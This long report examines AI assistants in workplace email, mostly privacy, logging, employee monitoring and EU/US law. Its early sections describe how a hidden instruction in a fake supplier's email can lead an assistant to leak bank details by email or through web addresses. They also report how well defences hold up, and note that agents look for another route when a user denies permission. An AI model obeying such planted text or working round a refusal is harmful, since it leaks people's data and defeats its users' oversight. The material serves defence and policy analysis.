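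Researchers have tested fixed limits against adaptive attackers less thoroughly. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent, which enforces rules outside the model, cut the success rate of attacks on a small model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get round Progent did no better, at 2.6%, but they tried only one such attack. Ma and colleagues measured a 7.7% attack success rate against Progent with a different model. Rules outside the model therefore don't stop every attack either, and their protection depends on how well somebody has written them.

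### Which limits suit the payroll officer

The table shows how each limit would affect the fake supplier's hidden line, which might be an instruction for the assistant to email the bank details or put them in a web address.

| Limit | Stops the email? | Stops the web address? | What the officer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before delivery | Only if it recognises the message | Only if it recognises the message | Little, apart from genuine mail held back by mistake |
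| No outside mail | Yes | Yes | Help with messages from auditors, suppliers and the tax authority |
| Closed web channels | No | Yes, if no route remains | Live web searches and some images |
| No right to send | Yes | No | One click per message, and unattended sending |
| Separate planner and reader | Yes, because the plan has no such step | Not if the summary can load images | Requests whose steps are in the mail |

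Removing the assistant's permission to send and closing its web channels would together have stopped both leaks. The officer could still get a full summary and ask the assistant to prepare what the auditors want. Preventing the assistant from reading outside mail would also have stopped both leaks, but the summary would have left out the auditors' message. For this job, limiting what the assistant can send leaves it more useful than limiting what it can read.

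Neither closing the web channels nor barring outside mail would stop the warehouse supervisor. If the assistant were not allowed to send email, it could at most leave the reply in the drafts folder. The figures would then stay private only if the officer read the draft before sending it.

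## Supervising the assistant and monitoring the staff

A payroll officer who reads each draft before sending it is supervising the assistant. "Oversight" can mean this or an employer monitoring its staff, and the same record can serve both purposes. A log entry showing that the officer asked the assistant to summarize a fake supplier's email at 9:04 helps an investigator trace the attack. It also shows the officer's manager that the officer was working at 9:04 and asked for a summary instead of opening the email.

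Some mandates cannot work without watching staff. MedTech Corp, for instance, had to count every employee's queries to enforce its monthly target.

### Approving actions one at a time

Copilot Cowork shows the user a preview to check before an email goes out, but some agents offer much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval prompts that give no context for the action, which leaves the user "essentially guessing".

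Even a full preview can leave out what the officer needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action. Suppose the assistant proposes a reply to a supplier with a spreadsheet attached. The preview shows a familiar address and a polite message, but not that a hidden line in the supplier's email prompted the attachment. In an attack like EchoLeak, the user gets no preview because the browser loads an image automatically.

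The best figures on how carefully people approve an AI's actions come from coding agents. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

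Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. According to the developer site Hyrax, human testers blocked 13.6% of 1,053 such commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

Anthropic was making automatic approval the default on several Claude Code plans at the time, so it had an interest in showing that human review works poorly. The result also may not carry over to email, because a payroll officer can probably spot a strange recipient more easily than a programmer can spot a harmful command. But pressing Send on a draft is also an approval, and an employee who sends dozens of drafts a day may pay little attention to the later ones.

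In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. In a study of 12 people's everyday AI use in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe checking an assistant's work less carefully but did not always notice when they were doing it. A firm therefore can't rely on asking employees whether they read their drafts.

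Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information; some reports fell into both groups. The reports show how approval fails but not how often, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

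The usual alternative to constant prompts is an automated check that users cannot inspect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed five commercial agents and 21 proposed designs and found this choice in many current systems.

A firm could also have the assistant ask for approval only when the answer matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that users read plans more carefully than prompts, though plans may also need correcting more often. In the payroll mailbox, the assistant could ask only before it sends an attachment or writes to a new outside address. The officer might then read each prompt properly. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user denies permission, so one refusal may not end an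 attack.

### What the vendors keep

If the officer approves a hostile action or never sees it, the firm needs records to find out what happened. An activity log lists events, such as the assistant reading a message. A content record holds the text of requests and answers, so it can reveal far more about the employee.

Microsoft's compliance suite, Purview, automatically logs each use of Copilot if the firm has auditing turned on. Microsoft lists fields for the user, the time, each email or file that Copilot accessed, and whether the software detected a prompt injection in it. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the log also contains the text of the conversation. An overview says the log captures prompts and responses, but the list of fields includes only their identifiers, and a training page says the log omits the text.

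Copilot's prompts and answers go into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. The employee cannot open this folder, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which find evidence for legal cases. Deleting a chat may not remove it from the folder. In an example from Microsoft, a firm keeps prompts for 30 days and an employee deletes one after 10. Compliance staff can still find it until the 30 days are up, and usually for a few days more. A legal hold prevents permanent deletion for as long as the hold lasts.

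Google's log shows who used Gemini, in which program and for what kind of action, such as summarising a thread, but Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists no field for the text of the request. A separate Gmail log records each time Gemini reads a message on a user's behalf, according to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025).

Administrators can search conversations from the standalone Gemini app in Vault, Google's archiving tool. In June, Google (2026) added retention rules and legal holds for these conversations, but they do not cover Gemini features inside Gmail. Workspace programs also have a Gemini side panel, which stores its conversations indefinitely by default. When Google (2026) introduced this history, administrators could schedule its automatic deletion but could not search it in Vault. An employer investigating an attack through Gemini in Gmail may therefore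 learn which messages Gemini read but not what it wrote.

The compliance service for ChatGPT Enterprise gives employers access to conversations, uploaded files and the assistant's saved memories, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that the data stored for workspace agents can also include details of calls to connectors.

Claude's audit log records events such as creating or deleting a chat. Anthropic says the log leaves out chat titles, but the same page lists the new name among the details recorded when a user renames a chat. An employee who renames a chat "complaint about my manager" may therefore reveal its subject to anyone who exports the log.

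The full text is available through Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets other software retrieve a firm's Claude records. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, the API returns each chat along with the user's email address, either for the whole organisation or for up to ten named people at a time. If an employee deletes a chat, its text disappears from these results, but an entry for the chat remains.

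The table compares how long the records last, according to Microsoft, Anthropic, the Google announcements above, and OpenAI, including its *Data governance and compliance* (2025).

| Product | Activity records | Text of requests and answers | Who can search the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 180 days by default | Depends on the firm's retention policy | Compliance staff |
| Gemini app | Depends on the log and the Google plan | Depends on the firm's Vault rules and settings | Vault administrators |
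| ChatGPT Enterprise | 30 days, unless the firm downloads them | Until the user deletes it, or a limit of at least 90 days | Workspace owners and connected compliance tools |
| Claude Enterprise | Six years in the activity feed | Until someone deletes it, or a limit of at least 30 days | Anyone with a suitable Compliance API key |

Transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines also last six years unless the firm sets a shorter limit. Like the activity feed, they exist only if the firm has turned on the Compliance API.

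A content record can expose people who never used the assistant. If the officer asks for a summary of sick-leave emails, the answer may describe a colleague's illness. A manager searching the officer's chats would see that description without opening the colleague's mailbox.

### Smart Reports

On 28 October 2026, Anthropic made a feature called Smart Reports generally available to Claude Enterprise customers. An administrator chooses a team and a period of up to 28 days, and Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts. It groups the work into categories, shows what each category cost, and points out common problems, such as a missing connector. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) quotes an engineer at Wix, a website-building company, who says each report there draws on tens of thousands of sessions.

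The reports also count sessions that produced nothing usable and sessions that were personal or off-topic, and show what they cost. A firm with a usage target might discover how much of its AI bill goes to sessions that employees run only to meet the target. Employees might then start to disguise those sessions as work.

Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* explains when a viewer can connect a session to a person. Smart reports are off by default, and so is a separate setting that allows attribution to individuals. While that setting is off, reports show "User" instead of names. If an owner of the firm's Claude account turns it on, names stay hidden until a viewer chooses to reveal them, and the system logs each reveal.

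Other protections apply regardless of the settings. Viewers cannot ask custom questions about subjects such as health, union activity or harassment complaints, and reports omit summaries of sessions that Claude identifies as involving these subjects. For personal conversations, reports also leave out individual sessions and names. These protections depend on Claude classifying each session correctly.

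Hiding names does little to keep people anonymous in a small team. If only one person at the firm handles maternity pay, a one-paragraph summary of a session about maternity pay identifies that person. An owner can also let team leads run reports on their own groups, and team leads are the people most likely to recognise somebody's work.

Anthropic says the reports are for understanding adoption and planning spending, and that employers should not use them to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions. The Austrian trade union federation, ÖGB, which represents about 1.2 million workers, doubts that this is enough. In ÖGB's *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), its digitalisation expert Sebastian Klocker warns that employers could use such tools to monitor and judge staff, whatever the tools' stated purpose. The federation wants a ban on using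 AI to permanently monitor performance and behaviour. It also wants employers to involve works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, before introducing AI systems, and to tell staff what data they collect and why.

ÖGB cites no case of an employer misusing Smart Reports, which had been generally available for only nine days. But its concern is reasonable, because the employer controls the attribution setting and Anthropic's rule against judging individuals is an instruction to customers. The concern applies even more to the underlying records, because a manager with access to the Compliance API can read a named employee's chats in full, without Smart Reports' limits on names and topics.

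### Monitoring as the product's purpose

Copilot and Claude produce records of staff as a by-product of helping them. Junior, an "AI employee" from the start-up Kuse AI, is meant to follow up on other people's work. Bloomberg Law's *Meet the New AI Coworker Who Won't Stop Snitching to Your Boss* (2026) describes messages that Junior sent to a sales team starting at 5:47 one Monday morning. Three proposals had gone out the previous week, and nobody had scheduled a follow-up.

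A useful reminder to an employee can become a report of that employee's failure if the manager also receives it. Copilot's main features would still work under a rule against using an assistant's records to judge individuals, but an assistant that reports to the manager would lose much of its purpose.

In 2026 Meta began recording its US employees to train AI. Software called the Model Capability Initiative captures their keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and takes periodic screenshots as they use hundreds of websites. Employees cannot opt out. Meta says models need real examples of how people use computers, according to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, which draws on reporting by Reuters and CNBC. Employees called the programme "dystopian" and worried that it would capture passwords, health information or immigration status.

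Meta's programme has a different purpose from an assistant's security log and collects much more. A screen recorder captures work done without AI as well as work done with it. Employees who never use an assistant may still appear in its records, but the records do not track their work. A screenshot of an open email also copies the words of its writer, who may not work at Meta.

Surveys suggest that workplace monitoring is common, but they provide little evidence about mailbox assistants. An RTÉ article cites a finding by Britain's Trades Union Congress that three in five workers had been under surveillance in their current or most recent job. It also cites a 2023 Resume Builder survey in which 96% of US firms with remote staff used some kind of monitoring software. The article gives no sample size or question wording for either survey. The results are also hard to compare, because one is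 a share of workers and the other a share of firms, and workers can report only the monitoring they know about.

Cawley (2026), in *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI monitoring*, reports near-unanimous support for a legal duty to tell staff about AI monitoring. This support does not show how many workers would accept the monitoring once they knew about it.

### Does security require full records?

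Security teams have a good argument for recording everything an assistant does. ShadowLeak left nothing unusual on the employee's screen or the employer's network, so an investigator would have needed records from the assistant itself. Nobody knows in advance which session an attacker will exploit. Anthropic advises firms to turn on recording before giving staff access, because a firm cannot fill gaps in the record later. But a complete record also shows what employees asked the assistant to do, so the firm seems unable to secure the assistant without monitoring staff.

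This argument supports keeping full records but not letting managers browse them. Suppose the firm uses Copilot and learns that the supplier's message was hostile. An investigator can search the activity log for that email's identifier and find every session in which Copilot read it, without seeing anyone's prompts. If the search finds 12 sessions, the investigator then has to read Copilot's answers in them, because one might include a web address containing bank details, but can leave the other employees' chats unread.

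Several restrictions could keep the search that narrow. Microsoft says that two Purview tools, which look for risky behaviour and improper messages, replace employees' names with pseudonyms. This works well for a first search, and the firm can restore a name when it needs to warn someone. Pseudonyms are less effective once an investigator reads the text, which may identify its author. They do not help when an eDiscovery search starts from a particular employee's mailbox.

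Keeping logs for only a short time limits what a curious manager can find, but it can also destroy evidence of an attack. A firm that checked its logs on 3 December 2026, when Cato disclosed ReLeak, could go back to early June with 180 days of records, to early September with 90, and to early November with 30. Microsoft had closed the code interpreter route on 17 September, so a 30-day log would contain nothing from the period when that attack worked.

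A sensible compromise is to keep the activity log longer than the text of chats. Claude's settings allow this, since its activity feed lasts six years even if the firm deletes chats after 30 days. An investigator looking into an old attack might then learn whose assistant was involved, but not what it disclosed.

A firm can also adopt a purpose limit, for example by allowing searches only to investigate security incidents. Software cannot easily distinguish a genuine investigation from a pretext, so the rule works only if somebody checks how people use the records. Google's investigation tool can require administrators to give a reason for their actions, and Smart Reports log each time a viewer reveals names. These logs are useful if somebody outside the manager's chain of command reads them. Privacy and labour law may impose further limits.

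Requiring two people to open a chat makes it harder for someone to read it on a pretext. Google's documentation describes a setting that requires a reviewer for bulk actions, but that setting might not stop a manager from looking up one employee. Microsoft gives access to prompts only to people with a special role, but this restriction does not require a second person. A firm could add its own rule that a security analyst may search the activity log alone but needs the agreement of someone outside the department, such as an employee representative, to read a chat. If an attack happens at night, the analyst might have to read the chat first and justify doing so in the morning.

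Together, these restrictions let the firm investigate an attack without giving managers routine access to what staff write. They don't remove monitoring entirely, because the text still exists and someone can access it.

### A grievance in the log

Suppose one of the 12 sessions belongs to a warehouse clerk. The investigator opens it with a second person's approval and finds the summary that included the supplier's message. Further down the chat, the investigator sees a draft grievance against the finance director, who also runs the IT department and is therefore the investigator's boss.

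The investigator had a good reason to open the session but has no security reason to read the draft grievance. Searching the chat for web addresses before reading it might have avoided the problem. The investigator should now leave the draft out of the report and not mention it to the director. The second person can check that this happens, which is a reason to choose someone who doesn't work for the director.

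Illingworth (2026) reports in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that, by the end of September 2026, no employer was known to have disciplined anyone for what they typed into a workplace AI tool. However, a case involving ordinary workplace messages shows how a search can widen. After one report of misuse at a BT contact centre in Dundee, the company reviewed three months of Teams messages and dismissed two employees. An employment tribunal later found the dismissals unfair and awarded the employees £26,396 and £31,553.

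If the clerk's draft accuses the director of asking staff to change suppliers' bank details, it could be evidence of fraud. The investigator should not decide alone whether to use it, and the director should have no part in the decision.

The attack may also have sent the draft itself to the outsider. The firm would then need to warn the clerk that a stranger may have the grievance, and that warning would reveal that someone at work had seen it too.

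## Privacy law: whose permission counts when software reads the mail

The warehouse clerk worked for the firm and could have known that it used an assistant, but many people who write to the payroll officer don't know this. When a supplier or an employee's doctor emails the officer, nobody asks their permission for a language model to read the message too.

Three groups have a stake in an email that a workplace AI assistant reads: the employee who has the assistant, the employer that supplied it, and the outside correspondents who never agreed to its use. European law protects the personal data of everyone in the mailbox and requires the employer to justify using it, so one person's permission does little to make the reading lawful. In the United States, federal interception law usually requires permission from only one party to a conversation, while California law requires it from all parties.

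### Who answers for the data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in a similar form after leaving the EU, divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A firm that gives its staff Copilot is normally the controller, and Microsoft is its processor. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), assigned the roles this way in a draft *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2024) of Copilot for its own staff.

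The payroll officer is neither a controller nor a processor, because the officer types requests on the firm's behalf. A vendor that uses the mail for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal justification. The firm must also have a written contract with each processor. It has no such contract with the company behind an employee's personal chatbot account, which is one reason pasting work mail there is a legal as well as a security problem.

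### Why an employee's consent rarely counts

A controller needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, and consent is the best known. Consent must be freely given, and the person must be able to refuse or withdraw it without being worse off. European regulators say in their joint guidelines on consent that employees' consent can seldom meet this standard, because employees may fear what happens if they refuse. The ICO takes a similar view in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers.

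Employees' consent is very unlikely to be valid when their employer requires them to use the assistant. At MedTech Corp, employees who didn't use it enough got warnings and then fines, so clicking "I agree" would not have shown that they consented freely. Turning the assistant on by default and letting employees switch it off doesn't produce consent either, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act. Consent might be valid if the assistant is off by default, the employee turns it on, and the choice has no consequences at work.

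Even then, the officer can consent only on their own behalf. The mailbox also contains other people's bank details and sick notes, and the officer has no authority to consent for those people.

Employers therefore need another legal basis. The employment contract rarely provides one, because the processing must be necessary to perform the contract, and the officer used to run the payroll without an assistant. Tax law requires the firm to report wages but not to use AI to do it. Public bodies can often rely on their official tasks, as the ICO did for Copilot.

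So a private firm usually has to rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal ground. The firm names an interest, such as saving staff time, shows that the processing is necessary for it, and weighs it against the interests of everyone affected, including people outside the firm. The DPO Centre, a British data protection consultancy, says a firm relying on this ground for Copilot must complete an assessment of that balance.

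Necessity is the difficult step. The firm has to consider whether something less intrusive would work reasonably well, though it doesn't have to prove that it would fail without the assistant. The Copilot trial that found a saving of 1.3 hours a week on email is decent evidence of a real interest, but much weaker evidence that the assistant needs to read the payroll mailbox, because the firm could get most of the benefit by turning it on only in other departments.

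### Telling people, and assessing the risk first

The firm must tell people what data it uses, why, who receives it and how long it is kept. It must also tell outsiders whose details arrive in someone else's email. The GDPR makes an exception when contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort, but the firm must then make the information public, usually in a privacy notice on its website. The ICO's draft concluded that its existing notice already covered Copilot. A private firm should be slower to reach that conclusion, because a notice that mentions only "IT suppliers" wouldn't lead a sick employee to expect an AI summary of their email.

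If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the firm must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the firm must consult the regulator. An assistant in a payroll mailbox will probably need an assessment, because it applies new technology to sensitive data about people who depend on the employer.

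The ICO's own draft shows how easily an organisation can fail to justify the need for a tool like this. It covered a pilot with about 30 users and listed members of the public among the people whose data Copilot might read. The ICO's internal reviewers complained that it contained "no real explanation of necessity". The project team replied that automation would free staff for more valuable work. That is a reason to want Copilot, but it doesn't show that a narrower tool would fail.

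The reviewers also asked the team to describe the intended uses in more detail. The team answered that Microsoft changes Copilot so often that any list would soon be out of date. This is fair, but it makes the legal task harder, since an employer can't assess processing it can't describe. For example, when Copilot gained the ability to send mail, an assessment that covered only summaries and drafts became incomplete.

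Public bodies have responded with more extensive and more frequent assessments. NHS England (2026) offers health organisations a template and suggests they may want separate assessments for particular uses of Copilot. In Denmark, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, 2026), a government assessment of Copilot, runs to 245 pages, and its second version came 12 weeks after the first. A firm of 500 people could hardly match that, but it can borrow from the published assessments and concentrate on the mailboxes where a mistake would do the most harm.

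### Bărbulescu and the employer who looks

Data protection law applies whenever the assistant processes a message. When the employer itself looks at what staff write, human rights law matters too. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week and found that he had also written to his brother and his fiancée, partly about intimate matters. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The Grand Chamber, the highest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, held by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated his right to respect for private life and correspondence, as SCL's *Employee Monitoring* (2017) reports.

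The case was against Romania, not the employer, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states. The court asked whether national judges had protected Bărbulescu properly, and set out what they should examine. Woods (2017) lists six factors:

1. Did the employer give clear notice, in advance, that it might monitor?
2. How much did it monitor, and did it read the content of messages or only record their flow?
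3. What reasons did it have?
4. Could it have used a less intrusive method?
5. What were the consequences for the employee?
6. Were there adequate safeguards?

The employee must also have a remedy in the national courts. In its later explanation of the ruling, the European Court of Human Rights (2020) adds that it matters whether the monitoring was limited in time and how many people saw the results.

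Bărbulescu knew about the ban on personal use, but the company apparently hadn't told him how far its monitoring would go or that it might read his actual messages. An employer could easily repeat this mistake by telling staff only that they "must use the assistant for work only", without warning them that compliance staff can search the chats.

A mailbox assistant mostly summarises the officer's mail for the officer, which is not monitoring in the *Bărbulescu* sense. The test applies once the employer opens the record. An investigator who traces one hostile email through the activity log and then opens 12 sessions can answer most of the test's six questions well. A manager who reads a month of an employee's prompts to see whether they are working hard would struggle with the third and fourth. Labour law may also require the employer to involve a works council before introducing the system.

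### What the Dutch and European assessments found

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, advised its members in December 2024 not to use Copilot, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025). SURF's assessment had identified four high privacy risks.

By September 2025, Microsoft had taken or promised enough measures for SURF to soften its advice and recommend restraint and limited use. *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), by Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the assessment, lists two medium risks and nine low ones. One medium risk is that Copilot's answers contain inaccurate or incomplete personal data. The other is that Microsoft keeps pseudonymised data about how people use the service for 18 months. The other nine risks are low only if each institution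 follows SURF's recommendations, which include blocking Copilot's access to Bing and monitoring the quality of the work.

*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that a reassessment in May 2026 left both medium risks and the advice in place. Kimmijser, who works for Microsoft, presents the result as confirmation that public bodies can use Copilot responsibly. That is compatible with SURF's advice but much more positive.

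Microsoft's "Workplace Harms" filter is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees by their workplace messages, so a manager who asks "who on my team has a bad attitude?" should get no verdict. Privacy Company rated the two remaining risks as medium partly because institutions could not adjust the filter or switch it off. SURF asked institutions to share any complaints about wrong filtering. A filter that removes too much could leave a payroll summary incomplete without the officer noticing.

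The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 as a whole in May 2021, before Copilot existed. In March 2024 it found that the Commission had broken the rules on limiting the purposes of processing, on transfers abroad and on unauthorised disclosures. heise online's *Microsoft 365* reported that the Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court.

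The EDPS closed the case in July 2025. According to its *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025), the Commission had by then specified which data Microsoft could process and for which purposes, and had restricted where the data could go. Microsoft must now tell the Commission about any request to disclose data held in Europe, unless European law requires secrecy. The EDPS stressed that its finding covered only the rules it had examined. A private firm can't treat the result as approval of Copilot, and may lack the Commission's power to negotiate a better contract.

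### When the mail leaves Europe

A European firm needs a legal basis for sending personal data to another country. For the United States, many firms rely on an agreement under which the EU treats certified American companies as offering adequate protection. The EU's top court struck down two earlier agreements and is now hearing an appeal over the current one. The court has let Microsoft intervene to defend it, according to *Microsoft allowed to intervene in EU-US data transfer framework appeal* (Newman, 2026).

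Storing the mailbox in Europe doesn't guarantee that its contents will stay there or beyond the reach of US authorities. A Microsoft executive told a French inquiry under oath in June 2025 that the company could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain European data, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The assistant's model may also run somewhere other than where the mail is stored. Copilot's flex routing setting can send this processing outside the EU at busy times, and TechRadar advises firms that leave it on to consider a new impact assessment. The blog post *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Anthropic became one of Microsoft's subcontractors for Copilot in January 2026 and that data sent to its models fall outside Microsoft's commitment to keep processing in Europe. The firm has to check these settings again whenever the vendor changes them.

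### American interception law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Email privacy falls mainly under two federal statutes. The Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986, forbids intercepting the contents of a communication. The Stored Communications Act, also from 1986, forbids unauthorised access to stored messages.

The first of the Wiretap Act's two large exceptions is consent, which only one party to the communication has to give. If the payroll officer agrees to let the assistant process incoming mail, the supplier does not have to agree. American courts have often inferred consent when employees kept using a system after clear notice of monitoring, even if they would have lost their jobs by refusing. The pressure that invalidates consent in Lyon therefore usually does not invalidate it in Ohio. The exception does not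 apply if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong.

The second exception covers a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (January 2026), a caller to a dental clinic sued over a telephone service that transcribed and analysed calls with AI. A federal court in Illinois dismissed the claim because the analysis was essential to the service (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). Microsoft or Google could make a similar argument for an assistant built into its mail service, but an outside company that connects to the mailbox would find it harder to do so.

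The Stored Communications Act exempts access that the provider of the service authorises. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court relied on this exemption to let an employer search email on its own system. The exemption applies less clearly when Microsoft or Google runs the servers, though the firm's contract and staff policy will usually authorise the access. Neither would let the firm use a password saved on a work laptop to open an employee's private Gmail account.

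Connecticut, Delaware and New York also require employers to tell staff before monitoring their email, and New York employers must get each new employee to acknowledge the notice. New York's law exempts routine processes that manage the volume of mail or protect the system, such as spam filtering. An assistant that writes summaries would not obviously qualify. None of the three laws gives the supplier or any other outside correspondent a right to notice.

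### The new suits over AI listeners

Most of the recent suits over AI tools rely on California's Invasion of Privacy Act, which requires the consent of everyone in a conversation. These suits mainly concern telephone calls and meetings. A company may record its own conversations with customers more freely than an outsider may listen in, so the central question is whether the AI vendor counts as the company's tool or as a third party.

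Courts in California disagree about when a vendor counts as a third party. Under the "extension" approach, it does only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes. The "capability" approachَ requires only that the vendor could do so. Federal judges adopted the capability approach in *Ambriz v. Google*, reported by Goodwin (2025), and in a case about an AI pizza-ordering assistant, described in Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Another judge followed in November 2025 in *Valencia v. Invoca*.

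The allegations against the meeting assistant Otter met the stricter test. In August 2026 a court let federal and California wiretap claims proceed because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter used conversations to develop its own models, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Granola, a rival that records from the user's own computer without appearing in the meeting, faces a similar suit. The plaintiffs there hope to defeat the federal one-party rule by arguing that violating California's law is itself the separate wrong that cancels the customer's consent, according to Bleicher and Landis's *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026).

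These rulings only allow the cases to go ahead, and the allegations remain unproven. They also apply imperfectly to email, because courts have generally read the Wiretap Act to cover messages caught during transmission, and the main California claim also concerns communications in transit. An assistant that searches the mailbox an hour after delivery is reading stored mail, while a feature that analyses each message as it arrives, like Copilot's "Prioritize my inbox", comes closer to interception. An employer can strengthen its position in California and in Europe by choosing a contract that bars the vendor from using the mail for its own purposes.

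### Does a machine "read" mail if nobody sees it?

Google's defenders have long compared automated scanning to spam filtering, which nobody regards as eavesdropping. Opponents argue that a machine can extract a diagnosis from an email, store it and act on it, and that the sender may then suffer the same harm as if a clerk had done so.

The first view is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which defines processing to include retrieving, consulting and using data, whether or not by automated means. When the assistant retrieves the supplier's message, the firm processes the supplier's personal data, even if the officer never opens the summary.

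American law is less settled. The Wiretap Act covers acquiring the contents of a message with a device and does not mention a human reader. Robertson's *Angry email users can take Google to court for keyword scanning* reported in 2013 that Judge Lucy Koh had allowed a wiretap suit over Gmail's automated scanning to proceed. The plaintiffs included people who had only written to Gmail users. Koh later refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, partly because consent might differ from person to person.

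The latest Gmail case, *Thele v. Google*, failed at an earlier step. The plaintiffs complained that Google had switched on Gemini features in Gmail without their consent. A federal court dismissed the suit in July 2026 because they had not identified any personal data that Gemini accessed, according to the lawyer Wen. Under the capability approach, a vendor may count as a third party because of what it could do with a conversation, but here what Gemini could read was not enough to establish a concrete harm. The court in *Lisota*, by contrast, accepted that secret listening by a telephone company's AI was an injury, though the claim failed for other reasons.

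The court in *Thele* also refused to consider an injunction because the plaintiffs could turn the feature off. An employee under a strict mandate can't do that, and neither can anyone who emails that employee. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

### Email to and from lawyers

American attorney-client privilege lets people keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), an employee wrote to her lawyer from a work laptop through a private, password-protected Yahoo account. The laptop saved copies of the pages, and the employer's lawyers read them after she sued. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the messages remained privileged. It added that even a clear company policy could not entitle the employer to read them.

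In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court denied privilege to an employee's emails to her lawyer, largely because she had sent them from her work account after the company warned that it might inspect email. Employees in dispute with their employer should keep emails with their lawyers out of any mailbox the firm's assistant can read.

The leading 2026 ruling concerns an AI chat rather than email. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to prepare about 31 documents about his defence without his lawyers asking him to. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that the government could read them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' text and disclose it to others, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.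 Judge Rakoff also wrote that Heppner had waived privilege over any privileged advice he typed in by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, a waiver that did not depend on anyone at Anthropic having read it.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the *Heppner* ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator would also lose the privilege. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend the ruling. Rakoff left room for a different result if a lawyer directs the client to use the tool. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the decision to mean that any use of AI waives privilege.

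Unlike Heppner's account, a workplace assistant is often covered by a business contract that promises confidentiality and bars training on the data. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that courts may treat such tools differently. If storing a lawyer's email with Microsoft doesn't waive privilege, it would be odd if letting Microsoft's software summarise it did. But an employee who pastes the same email into a personal chatbot account is much closer to Heppner's position. And a question the officer asks Copilot about a legal dispute is not a message to a lawyer, even if the contract keeps it confidential.

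### Three messages in the payroll mailbox

The officer's sister writes to the work address about her divorce. In Europe, *Bărbulescu* protects some private life at work even if the firm bans private use of its email, so a ban alone doesn't permit unlimited monitoring. The firm could tell staff to move such messages to a folder that the assistant can't search, and its investigators should stop reading once they see that a message is private. In the United States, the firm can usually inspect its own mail system after giving notice. In either place, the sister has little protection if the officer asks the assistant for a summary of the morning's mail, which copies her news into the saved chat.

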